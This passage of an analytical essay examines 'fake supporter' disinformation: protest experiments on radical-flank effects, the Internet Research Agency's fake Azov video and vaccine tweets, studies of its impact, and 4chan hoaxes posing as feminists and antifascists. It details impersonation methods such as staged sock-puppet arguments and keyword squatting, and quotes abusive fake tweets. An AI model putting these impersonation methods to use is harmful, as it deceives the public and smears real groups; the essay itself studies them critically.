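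The destructive groups did not reduce support for the wider cause either. People who read about them were no less willing to cut down on meat in the first experiment and no less supportive of climate policies in the second. This contradicts five of the six earlier experiments, in which extreme protest reduced support for the cause. One possible reason is that everyone in the newer experiments also read about a respectable group before answering, which may have reminded them that they could reject the stone-throwers and keep their opinions about the climate.

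The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory is a British survey from 2022. Ostarek and colleagues questioned the same people before and after a wave of motorway protests by Just Stop Oil, a group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate activism and has an interest in such results, but the study itself appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which makes it more plausible that the protests caused the rise. But awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't randomly assigned, and people who followed the news that fortnight may have changed their minds because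 of something else in it.

Other experiments make the effect look less dependable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had 485 British participants read about two student groups, PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, that wanted greener catering at a university. In the main comparison, PlanetVeg was always peaceful, while SuperGreens was either peaceful or violent. PlanetVeg had more support when SuperGreens harassed people and injured a security guard. In a second experiment, on an American movement against fracking, the clearer result was that the radicals lost support by contrast with the moderates. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

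The gain for PlanetVeg had an effect size of 0.50. Kane (2025) repeated the comparison with 127 Americans in *Replication of The Radical Flank* and found an effect of 0.03. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so the result is evidence against an effect as large as 0.50 but is compatible with the 0.14 found in the larger experiments. Detecting an effect of 0.14 reliably would take roughly 1,600 participants.

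### Harm to the policy

An experiment with 8,001 French participants is the best evidence that extreme activists can reduce support for a policy. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared a control group with people who read about one of four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Relative to the control group, the extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme protests.

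Because the experiment had a control group, this result is advocate backfire in the strict sense, which the experiments on rude speakers never clearly found. The French experiment also produced no sign that extreme protest helped a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each version had about 1,600 readers, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 quite easily. The gain for moderates may therefore depend on details such as how recently people have read about the moderate group and how prominent it was in what they read.

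German participants reacted differently. In June 2023, for *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave about 1,700 people a news report about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists either demonstrated in the park next to the building or blocked the adjacent street. The location was the same, so the blockade itself was the main difference. Readers disliked the blockade, but their support for the activists' demands did not change significantly, even when the report described an angry driver trying to drag a protester away. The participants, recruited through social media and the researchers' own mailing lists, rated the park demonstration 8 out of 11 on average, so many of them probably had settled views in favour of climate action.

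Extreme protest can even strengthen concern about the issue. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants thought activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building were less moral than activists who held placards, and supported them less. But in the British experiment, the extreme protest made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it. Nylund suggests that people may distinguish between activists and their cause more clearly for climate change than for other movements.

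Disruptive protest may affect opinion on a narrow issue, such as a bicycle lane, differently from opinion on a broad one like the climate, as an experiment by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt suggests. Some participants read a news article about a disruptive climate protest before answering questions, while others answered the same questions without an article. The protests included a road blockade against new motorways in Denmark and the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports that readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but their general concern about the climate did not change. Those who read about the motorway blockade became slightly more favourable to building motorways.

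The shopkeeper could hope for something similar. Residents might go on thinking that cycling is good for the town but turn against the particular lane that the horrible cyclists want, because a specific proposal is more clearly tied to the people demanding it than a general concern is. This could explain some of the disagreement between the studies, although they also differ in country, tactics and questions asked. Vandeweerdt found the backlash much smaller than the gain in attention, and the extra attention could win the lane some new supporters.

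### Different readers, different months

Most of these experiments record what people think a few minutes after reading about a group they have never heard of. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) instead followed two real German groups over several years. Fridays for Future mainly held authorised marches, while Last Generation blocked roads and vandalised property. The researchers used the AI model GPT-4-Turbo to classify opinions of Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets, and checked samples of its classifications against human judgements.

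After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, comments about Fridays for Future were more favourable at left-leaning outlets, and more hostile at right-leaning ones, than the researchers would have expected from coverage of Fridays for Future alone. The radicals seem to have made the moderates look reasonable to left-leaning readers but guilty by association to right-leaning ones. As coverage of Last Generation accumulated over the years, however, comments at left-leaning outlets became less favourable to Fridays for Future than expected from the same baseline. People who comment on news articles are not a cross-section of the public, and 88% of the comments at right-leaning outlets were unfavourable in any case.

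Reimer (2025) also found that observers sometimes consider the same action, such as blocking a road, more acceptable if they agree with the cause, and that conservatives tend to consider every kind of protest less acceptable than progressives do. *The activist's dilemma*, by contrast, found that ideology made little difference. These findings can both be true if sympathisers are more lenient to begin with but still prefer their own side to avoid extreme tactics.

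Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests could worsen people's attitudes to animals in the short term and weaken their support for treating animals differently. The same group's later research suggests that the damage doesn't last. A fake supporter might still do harm by posting in the week before a vote, but a lasting change in opinion seems less likely.

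Studies of real events have also had mixed results. Dasch and colleagues cite research in which an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and Green parties won fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. They also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, in which having both violent and nonviolent protests nearby predicted more support among conservatives for the protesters' main policy goals.

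### What the author of a fake cannot control

In nearly all the experiments, the activists who behaved badly lost support themselves. Someone who plants fake supporters needs the damage to reach the real campaign or the policy, and the studies disagree about those effects.

The effect of the shopkeeper's cyclist depends largely on whether the neighbours see him and the campaign as one group. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit more if they publicly distance themselves from radicals. They expect the benefit to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the two factions are one, "accurately or not". They tested neither prediction. The shopkeeper is trying to create that impression, but he can't control how the campaign responds. It may say that nobody there has heard of the man and invite residents to a polite meeting about accident statistics. Residents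 would then have a respectable group to compare him with, as the readers in those experiments did.

In the invented example, 1,400 residents see and believe the posts. If they react like readers in the American climate experiment, their support for the campaign rises by about 4 points, or roughly half a point across the town, and their opinion of the lane doesn't change. If they react like the Danish readers, their support for the lane falls a little. The shopkeeper would have trouble finding out which had happened. With the spread of answers assumed earlier, even a poll of 1,000 residents would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, three times the change he would be looking for.

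## Russian accounts posing as abusive supporters: the Dutch referendum of 2016 and the vaccine debate

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, very probably tried the fictional shopkeeper's tactic on a national vote. It paid young Russians to write pro-Russian and anti-Western posts under false identities, and Twitter eventually attributed 4,256 accounts to it. Some of its staff posed as Americans, including young black activists, gun-loving housewives and conservative veterans. Swed, Dassanayaka and Volchenkov (2024), in *Keeping it Authentic*, explain that each account had to stay in character or readers would stop believing in it. They cite research that classed more than half of the accounts' messages as camouflage, such as complaints about Mondays.

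The staff also staged arguments with each other, according to *Behind the Dutch Terror Threat Video* (2016), an article by Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material. Two or three employees would sit side by side, one making a claim and the others supporting or questioning it, until the pro-Russian view won. The employee who argued the losing side was using a straw man sock puppet.

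### A threat to Dutch voters

The Netherlands was due to hold a referendum on 6 April 2016 on an association agreement between the European Union and Ukraine. On 18 January, a new YouTube channel called "Patriot" released its first video, in which six armed men posed as supporters of a yes vote. They claimed to belong to Ukraine's Azov Battalion, spoke in Ukrainian, burned a Dutch flag and threatened terrorist attacks in the Netherlands if voters rejected the agreement.

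Azov was a plausible choice because it was a far-right unit, and Bellingcat notes that some of its real fighters had made antisemitic remarks or wore Nazi tattoos. Those were mostly the acts of individuals, but the men in the video claimed to speak for the whole battalion. A viewer who believed them had less reason to dismiss them as a few cranks, which is the third step of the chain.

Bellingcat reconstructed the first hour of the video's spread:

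| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:30 | "Patriot" uploads the video |
| 14:16 | "Artur 32409", a newly registered user, links to it on a politics forum and thanks the fighters |
| 14:20 to 14:44 | Two new accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, share it 30 times, almost entirely in pro-Ukrainian groups |
| 14:38 | "Solomiya Yaremchuk", a blogger who presents herself as a Ukrainian admirer of Azov, publishes Artur's text word for word |

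Soon afterwards, a user called "Faost" wrote on another forum that he was very pleased with the soldiers, and four minutes later "kreelt" started the same thread on yet another site. The fake supporters therefore included both the men with the flag and the accounts posing as ordinary Ukrainians who cheered them on. Few Dutch voters probably read those forums. Bellingcat thinks that whoever ran the accounts wanted the video to look as if it had come from Ukraine, and a journalist looking for its origin would have found apparent Ukrainians applauding it.

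"Solomiya Yaremchuk" also posted in a supposedly pro-Ukrainian group called "Harsh Banderite", where members joked about blowing up the Kremlin and killing civilians in eastern Ukraine. Bellingcat describes two kinds of character in the network: Ukrainians fed up with their own government, and Ukrainians so extreme that pro-Russian groups could point to them as proof of Ukrainian radicalism.

The description under the video linked to a supposed original on Azov's official channel, but the link led to a deleted video that no archive had saved. The next morning, a screenshot appeared that seemed to show the original in place. Someone had pasted in the thumbnail about a pixel too low. Yury Gorchakov, a Russian nationalist in St Petersburg who defended the screenshot online, probably made it. Posts sharing the screenshot gave a new explanation, that Azov had staged the whole thing as an obvious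 fake so that people would blame Russia.

### How firmly the evidence points to St Petersburg

Bellingcat took it as established that the video was fake and focused on who had spread it. The channel was brand new and nobody had mentioned the video online, so a stranger could hardly have found it within 46 minutes without knowing its title. "Artur" was therefore almost certainly in touch with the people who made it. His other writing appeared under different names too. When he told a story about someone being mugged for their groceries in Kyiv, "Viktoria Popova" published the same text ten minutes later, and it soon appeared on the news site pohnews.org.

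That site is the link to the Internet Research Agency. The person who managed its social media page and the person who managed the page of whoswhos.org, a site the Agency had paid for, used photographs of the same stranger. The two sites also published similar short articles. Separately, "Faost", "kreelt" and an account that promoted pohnews.org articles had all posted from internet addresses that began with the same three numbers. But the fourth number was hidden, so up to 256 different addresses would have matched.

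This is very good evidence that a group of fake accounts launched the video together. It also makes the Agency the likeliest operator of those accounts, though that inference depends heavily on one borrowed set of photographs. The evidence that the Agency filmed the video is weaker, and Bellingcat concludes only that the network spread the video and "likely created" it. Two years earlier, Gorchakov had been credited with uploading another fake, in which members of a Ukrainian nationalist group seemed to execute a civilian. That leaves open the possibility that sympathisers outside the Agency made the Azov film and passed it to the Agency's staff. Bellingcat found no confession or payment record that would settle the question.

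### What the vote can and cannot show

Dutch voters rejected the agreement. That is what the makers of the video wanted, but it isn't evidence that the video worked.

Most of the Dutch press, including the newspapers *NRC* and *de Volkskrant* and the broadcaster NOS, treated the video as a probable fake. GeenStijl, a popular blog that opposed the agreement, did not say whether it was real. Jan Roos, a leading campaigner for a no vote, suggested that the threat was genuine, and another site on the no side printed the doctored screenshot as proof. Three days before the referendum, Bellingcat judged that the video had "minimal impact", because the only people it swayed seemed to be in the no camp already. Voters already in that camp had no support to withdraw. The video might have made them keener to vote, which matters in a referendum, but nobody measured that.

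Voters heard much else about Ukraine. Four days before the vote, Thierry Baudet, a prominent figure in the no campaign, tweeted a video and claimed that a man had been lynched in the Ukrainian parliament. Van der Noordaa wrote on the fact-checking site StopFake that the footage showed politicians fighting. The national result combines any effect of the Azov video with the effects of Baudet's tweets, the ordinary arguments about trade and corruption, and voters' opinions of their own government.

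Even a measured effect would be hard to interpret. A Dutch voter who believed the threat might have decided that Ukrainians were horrible people, which is how the tactic is meant to work. She might also have reasonably concluded that closer ties with a country whose soldiers threaten terrorism would be dangerous. That reason for voting no has little to do with disliking an advocate, and a rude tweet would not give voters the same reason.

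### Insults in favour of vaccines

In the American vaccine debate, Russian accounts came closer to the shopkeeper's method. A 2018 study led by David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University, drew on nearly 1.8 million tweets from July 2014 to September 2017. His team identified Russian trolls using lists of accounts published by NBC News and the technology site Recode (MedCity News, 2018). Those accounts were 22 times as likely as the average user to tweet about vaccines, according to Broniatowski's slides for the work, *Hidden Agendas for Online Vaccination* (2019).

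The team looked most closely at one hashtag, #VaccinateUS, which came almost entirely from Russian trolls. They found 253 messages from more than 100 accounts with common American names such as Kevin Scott and Jessica Bowers. MDedge's *Russian Twitter bots and trolls amplify vaccine controversy* reports that 43% of the messages favoured vaccines, 38% opposed them and 19% were neutral. This mixture was unusual because other vaccine hashtags clearly belonged to one side.

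Some of the messages in favour of vaccination were civil, such as one about the number of children vaccines save each year. Others were contemptuous. The nastiest of those reprinted by Relias Media was: "You can't fix stupidity. Let them die from measles, and I'm for #vaccination!" Another writer ended a friendship with someone who thought vaccines cause autism, and advised them to try thinking with their brain. One message asked parents whether they still treated their children with leaves, and another told them that their children were not their property. Parents who distrust compulsory vaccination already fear that its supporters believe something close to this.

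Broniatowski's slides list "Anti-Vax is Stupid" among the main themes of the pro-vaccine messages. The 43% includes all 109 tweets in favour of vaccination, whether abusive or polite, so it does not measure how many posed as obnoxious supporters. The contempt did not necessarily look foreign, since real supporters of vaccination sometimes call their opponents stupid too, and the team found that the themes on both sides mostly matched those of the ordinary Twitter debate.

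### Discrediting vaccines or starting a fight

Someone who wanted to turn hesitant parents against vaccination could well have written the measles tweet, since a parent who reads it sees a supporter of vaccines wishing death on children. The Agency's accounts also spread false claims about the dangers of vaccines, so it would make sense for the Agency to frighten parents with one account and insult them with another.

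The anti-vaccine messages weaken this explanation. If the writers had wanted to discredit vaccination, they would presumably have made its opponents sound reasonable. Instead, one message warned that the Illuminati were behind vaccines, and another claimed that only the elite got clean ones. These would embarrass a serious opponent of vaccination about as much as the measles tweet would embarrass a doctor. In the Azov case, all the ugly behaviour came from one side, whereas here it came from both.

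Broniatowski's team therefore favoured the view that the accounts were trying to cause discord. DW's *Russian trolls 'promoting discord' over vaccines* quotes their finding that the trolls gave "equal attention" to both sides and seemed to write to provoke replies and prolong the argument. The messages also brought up religion, race and class, which is unusual in American arguments about vaccines. The Agency's staff did the same with many other subjects, so vaccines may have been just another subject to argue about. Broniatowski told Relias Media that his team could describe patterns of behaviour but could not "say anything explicitly about intent".

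A later study concluded that the Agency posted many of its vaccine tweets partly to make its fake characters convincing. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Polarizing Tweets by Russian Trolls on Vaccination Targeted Groups in 2016*, Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson examined 2.8 million tweets from 2,689 of the Agency's accounts and sorted the accounts into nine types of persona. Only 1,968 of the tweets, about 0.07%, dealt with the vaccine debate. Among the accounts that posed as Trump supporters, 17% mentioned vaccines, and more than half of those tweets were hostile to them. Only 2% of the accounts that posed as liberal opponents of Trump mentioned vaccines, and they leaned towards supporting them.

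The Agency's liberal characters hardly mentioned vaccination, though they were the obvious choice for a campaign to make supporters of vaccines look vile. On balance, the evidence suggests that the Agency was mainly trying to inflame both sides, and partly building up its characters. The accounts behind the contemptuous tweets may still have been fake supporters in the strict sense, because making each side look despicable is a way to start a fight between them. Mark Dredze, one of Broniatowski's co-authors, also pointed out that inflaming both sides can have the same result as discrediting supporters. In a press release reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Russian Trolls and Bots Influence Vaccine Discussion on Twitter*, he said that playing both sides erodes trust in vaccination.

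Broniatowski told MedCity News that people who come across the vaccine debate tend to delay vaccination and trust their doctors less. He was describing a different process from advocate backfire, because people can react this way without disliking anyone, as long as they get the impression that the experts disagree. Two polite accounts could create that impression as well as two rude ones.

Hardly anyone seems to have read the #VaccinateUS tweets. *Why a Russian Anti-Vaccine Trolling Operation Failed to Resonate on Twitter* (Vanian, 2018) reports that, according to Broniatowski, virtually no real users responded. He called the hashtag "the anatomy of a failed information campaign". The wording was often unnatural, and the messages contained no images or links and rarely mentioned other users, so they were unlikely to spread beyond the accounts' own followers. "Sometimes they are just trying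 stuff," Broniatowski said. In *Are Russian bots being used to sow division over vaccines?* (Respectful Insolence, 2018), the surgeon David Gorski, a veteran critic of the anti-vaccine movement, complained that headlines had inflated a small effort, noting that the team's comparison of known bots and trolls rested on 899 tweets over three years.

### Measuring the whole Russian campaign

Two research teams have tested whether the Agency's accounts as a whole changed American opinion. Neither found that they did.

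Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential election. The users answered surveys in April and just before the vote, and said afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected all 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. They could not tell which posts the users had looked at, so "exposure" means that a post was in a user's feed.

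The researchers estimate that at least 32 million American users had one or more of the Russian posts in their feeds, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% of users for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user's feed contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

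People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their opinions differently from other people, either on eight policy issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and tariffs on China, or on how far apart the two candidates were. The estimated relationships averaged about 0.05 standard deviations, and for 17 of 18 measures the researchers could rule out anything larger than 0.2. They also found no sign of a shift in votes. They estimated that the posts changed Donald Trump's share by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from −1.15 to 0.78.

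Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They did so in October 2017 and again in November, and used Twitter's records to see who had interacted with the Agency's accounts in between. The researchers suspected that the Agency was imitating stereotypes of each party to increase dislike between them. Someone who watched a friend argue with a fake Democrat, for example, might think worse of Democrats. So they asked people to rate the other party from 0 to 100, and whether they would mind working with its members or having one marry into the family. They also measured people's political views and which political accounts they followed. None of the six measures changed noticeably.

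Only 44 people in the main analysis had interacted with the accounts for the first time that month, against 1,106 who had not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed an effect as large as that of the rude television hosts. The researchers repeated the analysis over a longer period, with 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, and again found no effect. For that period, however, they could only measure how liberal or conservative people said they were.

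### Why a null result is not a test of the tactic

Both teams averaged over everything the Agency's accounts posted. Most of that was camouflage, news links or ordinary praise for a position, which aims to win people over. If a small share of posts put people off the positions they praised, the average could easily hide the effect. Effects could also cancel out. If a fake liberal's insults push readers two points to the right, and a fake conservative's insults push other readers two points to the left, both fakes have worked but average opinion has not moved.

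Bail and colleagues also measured contact with the accounts in a way that leaves out readers who find a post disgusting and scroll past, the people a fake supporter hopes to reach. They counted people who liked or retweeted a troll's post, followed a troll, liked a tweet that mentioned one, or had a friend who mentioned one. Eady and colleagues would have counted the disgusted readers if the post was in their feeds. But most of the trolls' posts appeared in a feed because someone the reader followed had retweeted them, and people mostly retweet what they agree with.

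The researchers also had little information about the people most likely to react, such as the independents and loyal partisans whom the rude television hosts put off. Bail and colleagues surveyed no independents, and they asked people how they felt about the opposing party, for which most of them already had little goodwill. Eady and colleagues included independents but asked about national issues on which everyone was already hearing many arguments from a presidential campaign, not about an unfamiliar proposal like the bicycle lane.

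Contact with the accounts was not random either, because people who were already polarised were more likely to encounter the trolls. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises this objection to the work of Bail and colleagues. It also mentions a working paper in which users whom the Agency's automated accounts had contacted later tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone. The working paper describes these results as correlational, and people may tweet differently without having changed their minds.

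### What the null results still rule out

None of this supports the claim that Russian fakes turned large numbers of Americans against anything. A fake supporter's posts have to reach people in the same way as the rest of the Agency's output, and most people's feeds contained very little of that output. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in ten of the Russian posts came from an obnoxious fake. The average user would then have had fewer than three of these posts in their feed each week in the last month of the election, alongside nearly a thousand posts from news media and politicians. At that rate, the first step of the chain would have failed for most of the public.

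The results are compatible with a modest effect on a few people. If a tenth of the exposed users had shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the average across all exposed users would have shifted by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for either team to detect. A large effect on many people, all in the same direction, would have been hard to miss in the 2016 data. Claiming that the Agency's impersonators had such an effect on Twitter would require evidence that outweighs those data.

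Both teams studied only Twitter, and Eady and colleagues did not examine images or videos separately, so little can be concluded from their results about something like the Azov film. Eady and colleagues also warn that a foreign campaign can have indirect effects. They suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its greatest influence by persuading Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to doubt the election. Similarly, once people know that a cause has fake supporters, its campaigners could disown a real but abusive supporter as a Russian troll, and its opponents could dismiss any real supporter in the same way.

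## Internet hoaxes in the name of feminists and antifascists, 2014 to 2020

By 2014, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were running false identities without pay, unlike the people the Internet Research Agency paid to do so. On 12 June of that year, three days before Father's Day, someone posted a plan on the site's "politically incorrect" board under the title "#EndFathersDay Straw Feminist". According to Know Your Meme's *#EndFathersDay*, the poster asked other users to spread the hashtag on Twitter and argue that fathers all over the country were refusing to pay child support, so the day should be for correcting fathers, not celebrating them.

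### #EndFathersDay

Many accounts that used the hashtag posed as Black women. *The Black Feminists Behind #YourSlipIsShowing* (Hampton, 2019) quotes one that claimed to be "tired of all these white women stealing our good black mens". Others wrote that fathers were useless.

*Raving Amazons* (Crockett, 2014) reproduces a comment in which an anonymous 4chan user explained why the hoaxers posed as Black women. He reasoned that the public associated feminism with white liberal women and with equality, but that if millions of people heard angry, bigoted women of colour, "feminism will never recover". I'Nasah Crockett, a Black feminist who helped to investigate the accounts, concluded that the hoaxers wanted to turn moderates away from feminism. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of a hoaxer's intent, although one anonymous comment doesn't show what everyone who joined in intended.

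BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Outing Hundreds Of Twitter Users Believed To Be 4chan Trolls* reports that the hoax was part of a longer project called "Operation: Lollipop". Its members came largely from men's rights and pick-up artist communities, and they had been posing as women of colour since at least 2013 to embarrass activists and set them against each other. One of the earliest accounts was called "NayNay Thompson". 4chan users also tried other hoaxes on feminists in 2014. *#EndFathersDay is the work of 4chan, not feminists* (Alfonso, 2014) describes one in which they tried to persuade women that men had invented sanitary pads to oppress them.

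Know Your Meme counted more than 40,000 tweets with #EndFathersDay in the first day. (Alfonso gives the same figure for #EndFathersDay and a second hoax hashtag combined.) Alfonso attributed the volume to an army of fake accounts, but activists later identified only a little over 200 suspected fakes, which would each have had to tweet about 200 times that day to reach the total. Unless the activists missed most of the fakes, real people must have written most of the tweets. McMurry's *Fox & Friends, Princeton Mom Freak Out over Fake #EndFathersDay Campaign* relays reports that only a few tweets supported ending Father's Day, and that the hashtag trended because other people used it to object.

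Journalists brought the hashtag to more people. On 13 June, *National Review* and the *Washington Examiner* reported it as a real feminist campaign. *Time* and the *Los Angeles Times* ran opinion pieces that used it in their headlines but made their own arguments against Father's Day. Bustle's *#EndFathersDay Trends on Twitter Thanks to Either Misguided Feminists or Internet Trolls* left the question open. Dunn (2014), in *#EndFathersDay*, a post for a Christian apologetics group, mentioned the talk of a hoax but still rebutted the hashtag.

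Other sites had already exposed the hoax that same day, about 24 hours after the 4chan post. The Fox News programme *Fox & Friends* still covered the hashtag on Father's Day. According to HuffPost, Tucker Carlson told viewers that it "started as a joke" but was catching on with feminists. His guest Susan Patton, who had written a book advising women to find husbands at university, said the people behind the tweets were "interested in ending men". Carlson and Patton come close to being a real example of the audience Overdorf and Schwartz had to imagine, one that didn't care who was really behind an argument.

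### #YourSlipIsShowing

Shafiqah Hudson, a freelance writer, spotted the fakes without technical data. She told Todd (*How Black women tried to save Twitter*, 2020) that she was looking for jobs when a strange tweet appeared in her timeline. Nobody she knew had heard of its author, who seemed to have joined Twitter two days earlier. She searched for the hashtag and found more new accounts with photographs of Black women and opinions that no Black feminist she knew would hold.

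The impostors' grammar also gave them away. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, but the impostors repeatedly used this "be" to talk about the future.

Hudson began labelling the accounts with the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which is what an older Southern woman might say to someone whose underskirt is visible. Other users added names so that people could block the accounts. Hudson said that she and others repeatedly reported the accounts to Twitter, which did nothing. She thinks the company had little reason to act, because advertisers liked to see large numbers of users.

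In Hudson's view, the people who fell for the hoax already disliked feminists, Black women or both. She was one of the hoaxers' targets, so she is not a neutral judge, but the coverage mostly fits her view. Much of the repetition of the hoax came from commentators who were already critical of feminism and, like the Dutch no voters who believed the Azov video, had little support to withdraw. One man quoted by Alfonso tweeted that the hashtag was "why no one can take modern feminists seriously", but nobody knows whether he took them seriously before seeing it.

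The exposure also harmed real users. Another 4chan user quoted by Crockett was pleased that people now suspected any account that did not seem to belong to a college-educated white woman. He exaggerated, but a real Black woman with a new account and an unusual opinion did risk being taken for a troll. Meanwhile, the hoaxers planned to pose as feminists of different races and start arguments about which of them benefited from being white.

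The hoax also continued after it was exposed. In March 2016 a photograph circulated that appeared to show two women protesting against Father's Day, but Snopes found that someone had altered the words on their signs. A columnist for American Press (2019) found the hashtag while researching a Father's Day column and briefly took it seriously. He wrote that it came back every year.

### Fake antifa accounts in 2017

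Antifa, short for anti-fascist, is an umbrella term for activists who confront far-right groups, sometimes violently. It has no headquarters and no official Twitter account, so anyone could register a name that looked official. *Source Hacking* (Donovan and Friedberg, 2019) calls this "keyword squatting", by analogy with buying up web addresses that somebody else will want. The Media Manipulation Casebook, an online collection of case studies, classes the fake accounts as "butterfly attacks", in which impostors pretend to belong to a social group, usually one that has to fight for representation, and copy its behaviour. According to *Butterfly Attack* (Gallagher, 2020), pranksters and extremists ran such accounts throughout 2017. They spread stories about antifa violence and tried to divide antifascists from liberals and from Black Lives Matter activists.

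In February 2017, a page associated with a Boston antifa group disappeared from Facebook, and two fake "Boston Antifa" pages quickly replaced it. Their creators mocked antifascists by exaggerating what they saw as contradictions in antifascist beliefs. The anarchist site *It's Going Down* identified them as far-right trolls about two weeks later. A Twitter account with a similar name, @AntifaBoston, praised gluten-free food at football stadiums in a tweet tagged with the location Vladivostok, according to Vice's *A Fake Antifa Account Was 'Busted' for Tweeting from Russia*. People can falsify location tags, so the tag is weak evidence that a Russian ran the account.

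One of the pranksters, Kevin Stafford, made "Boston Antifa" parody videos and appeared on Fox News in July as a representative of antifa. The host, Jesse Watters, believed Stafford had written an open letter on *It's Going Down*. When Watters asked whether a stabbed police horse was a racist Trump supporter, Stafford said yes. *It's Going Down* identified him as a troll the next day, and Stafford admitted the deception, but Donovan and Friedberg found that Fox News left its tweet of the exchange online without a correction. The following March, a *New York Times* opinion column treated another of the fake accounts as genuine.

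In August 2017, eleven days after the far-right march in Charlottesville, other people tried to make antifascists look vicious rather than ridiculous, as Stafford had. Accounts with antifascist names posted pictures of battered women with captions saying that women who had voted for Trump deserved it. One picture showed the British actress Anna Friel and came from a 2007 campaign against domestic violence, according to BBC News' *Far-right smear campaign against Antifa exposed by Bellingcat* (2017). One account's only posts were 29 such images, all within four hours. Another account, apparently also fake, posed as a disgusted Trump supporter and asked why antifa was hitting women. Fake accounts had also accompanied the Azov video, but those accounts applauded it.

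Prominent far-right figures shared the pictures. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, found the call for them on 4chan within about a day and told the BBC that the attempt was "pretty clumsy". Many of the accounts were only hours old and had hardly any followers.

Real antifascists complained that the fakes sounded like caricatures of Stalin. "We don't issue calls to violence," one told Voice Media Group, though the same person described confronting white supremacists in the street and publishing their personal details. Someone set up a Twitter account called @antifachecker to list genuine accounts. It could help readers who thought to look there, but they had no particular reason to trust it over the accounts it called fake.

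### A call to violence in June 2020

The third episode began on 31 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. An account called @ANTIFA_US tweeted "Tonight's the night, Comrades" and said it was time to move into white residential areas and "take what's ours". The account was created that month, according to a screenshot described in FactCheck.org's *Viral Tweet 'Alert' Wasn't From Antifa* (2020). It had only a few hundred followers, according to a CNN report republished by Click2Houston as *White supremacists pose as Antifa online, call for violence*.

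Some of the people who believed the fake antifa account had much more influence than its followers. American law enforcement cited the account as an example of left-wing radicals trying to incite violence, according to Good Morning America's *Twitter removes account of white nationalist group posing as antifa online*. Jewish Journal's *Twitter Removes White Supremacist Group's Fake Antifa Account* reports that the president's son Donald Trump Jr. also pointed to it as evidence of antifa's role in the unrest.

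Twitter suspended the account within about a day and announced on 1 June that it belonged to Identity Evropa, a white nationalist group also known as the American Identity Movement. The company said it had caught the group running fake accounts before. NBC News broke the story in *White nationalist group posing as antifa called for violence on Twitter* (Collins, Zadrozny and Saliba, 2020), and other outlets repeated it, all relying on Twitter for the attribution. The screenshot slightly supports the attribution, since the profile gave its location as "iE" and showed a flag with the letters "IE". The attribution is probably right, because Twitter can see login data that outsiders can't and had no obvious motive to blame the wrong group.

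Screenshots of the tweet kept spreading on Facebook after the suspension, even though the night of the threat had passed. But this one tweet was a tiny part of what Americans were reading about antifa. DFRLab's *The disinformation campaign to define U.S. protesters as 'terrorists'* (2020) counted about 16 million mentions of the word on Twitter between 25 May and 7 June, most of them deeply negative. The president was also threatening to designate antifa a terrorist organisation. Nobody could say how much Identity Evropa had affected people's opinions of antifascists by mid-June.

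That September, rumours spread that antifascists had started wildfires in Oregon. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Misidentification* traces the supposed evidence to apparently honest mistakes and inferences by public officials. It lists fake antifa accounts among several groups that amplified the evidence. By then, enough people were ready to believe stories about antifascists that one could start by accident and spread without a hoaxer inventing it.

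### How a few accounts come to stand for a movement

In June 2014, ten days before the Father's Day hoax, someone petitioned the White House to declare feminism a hate group. *Declare Feminism A Hate Group* (D.D., 2014) offers the popularity of another hashtag, #KillAllMen, as proof. Most readers would not conclude so much about millions of people from a hashtag, but milder versions of the inference are common, and the third step of the chain depends on them.

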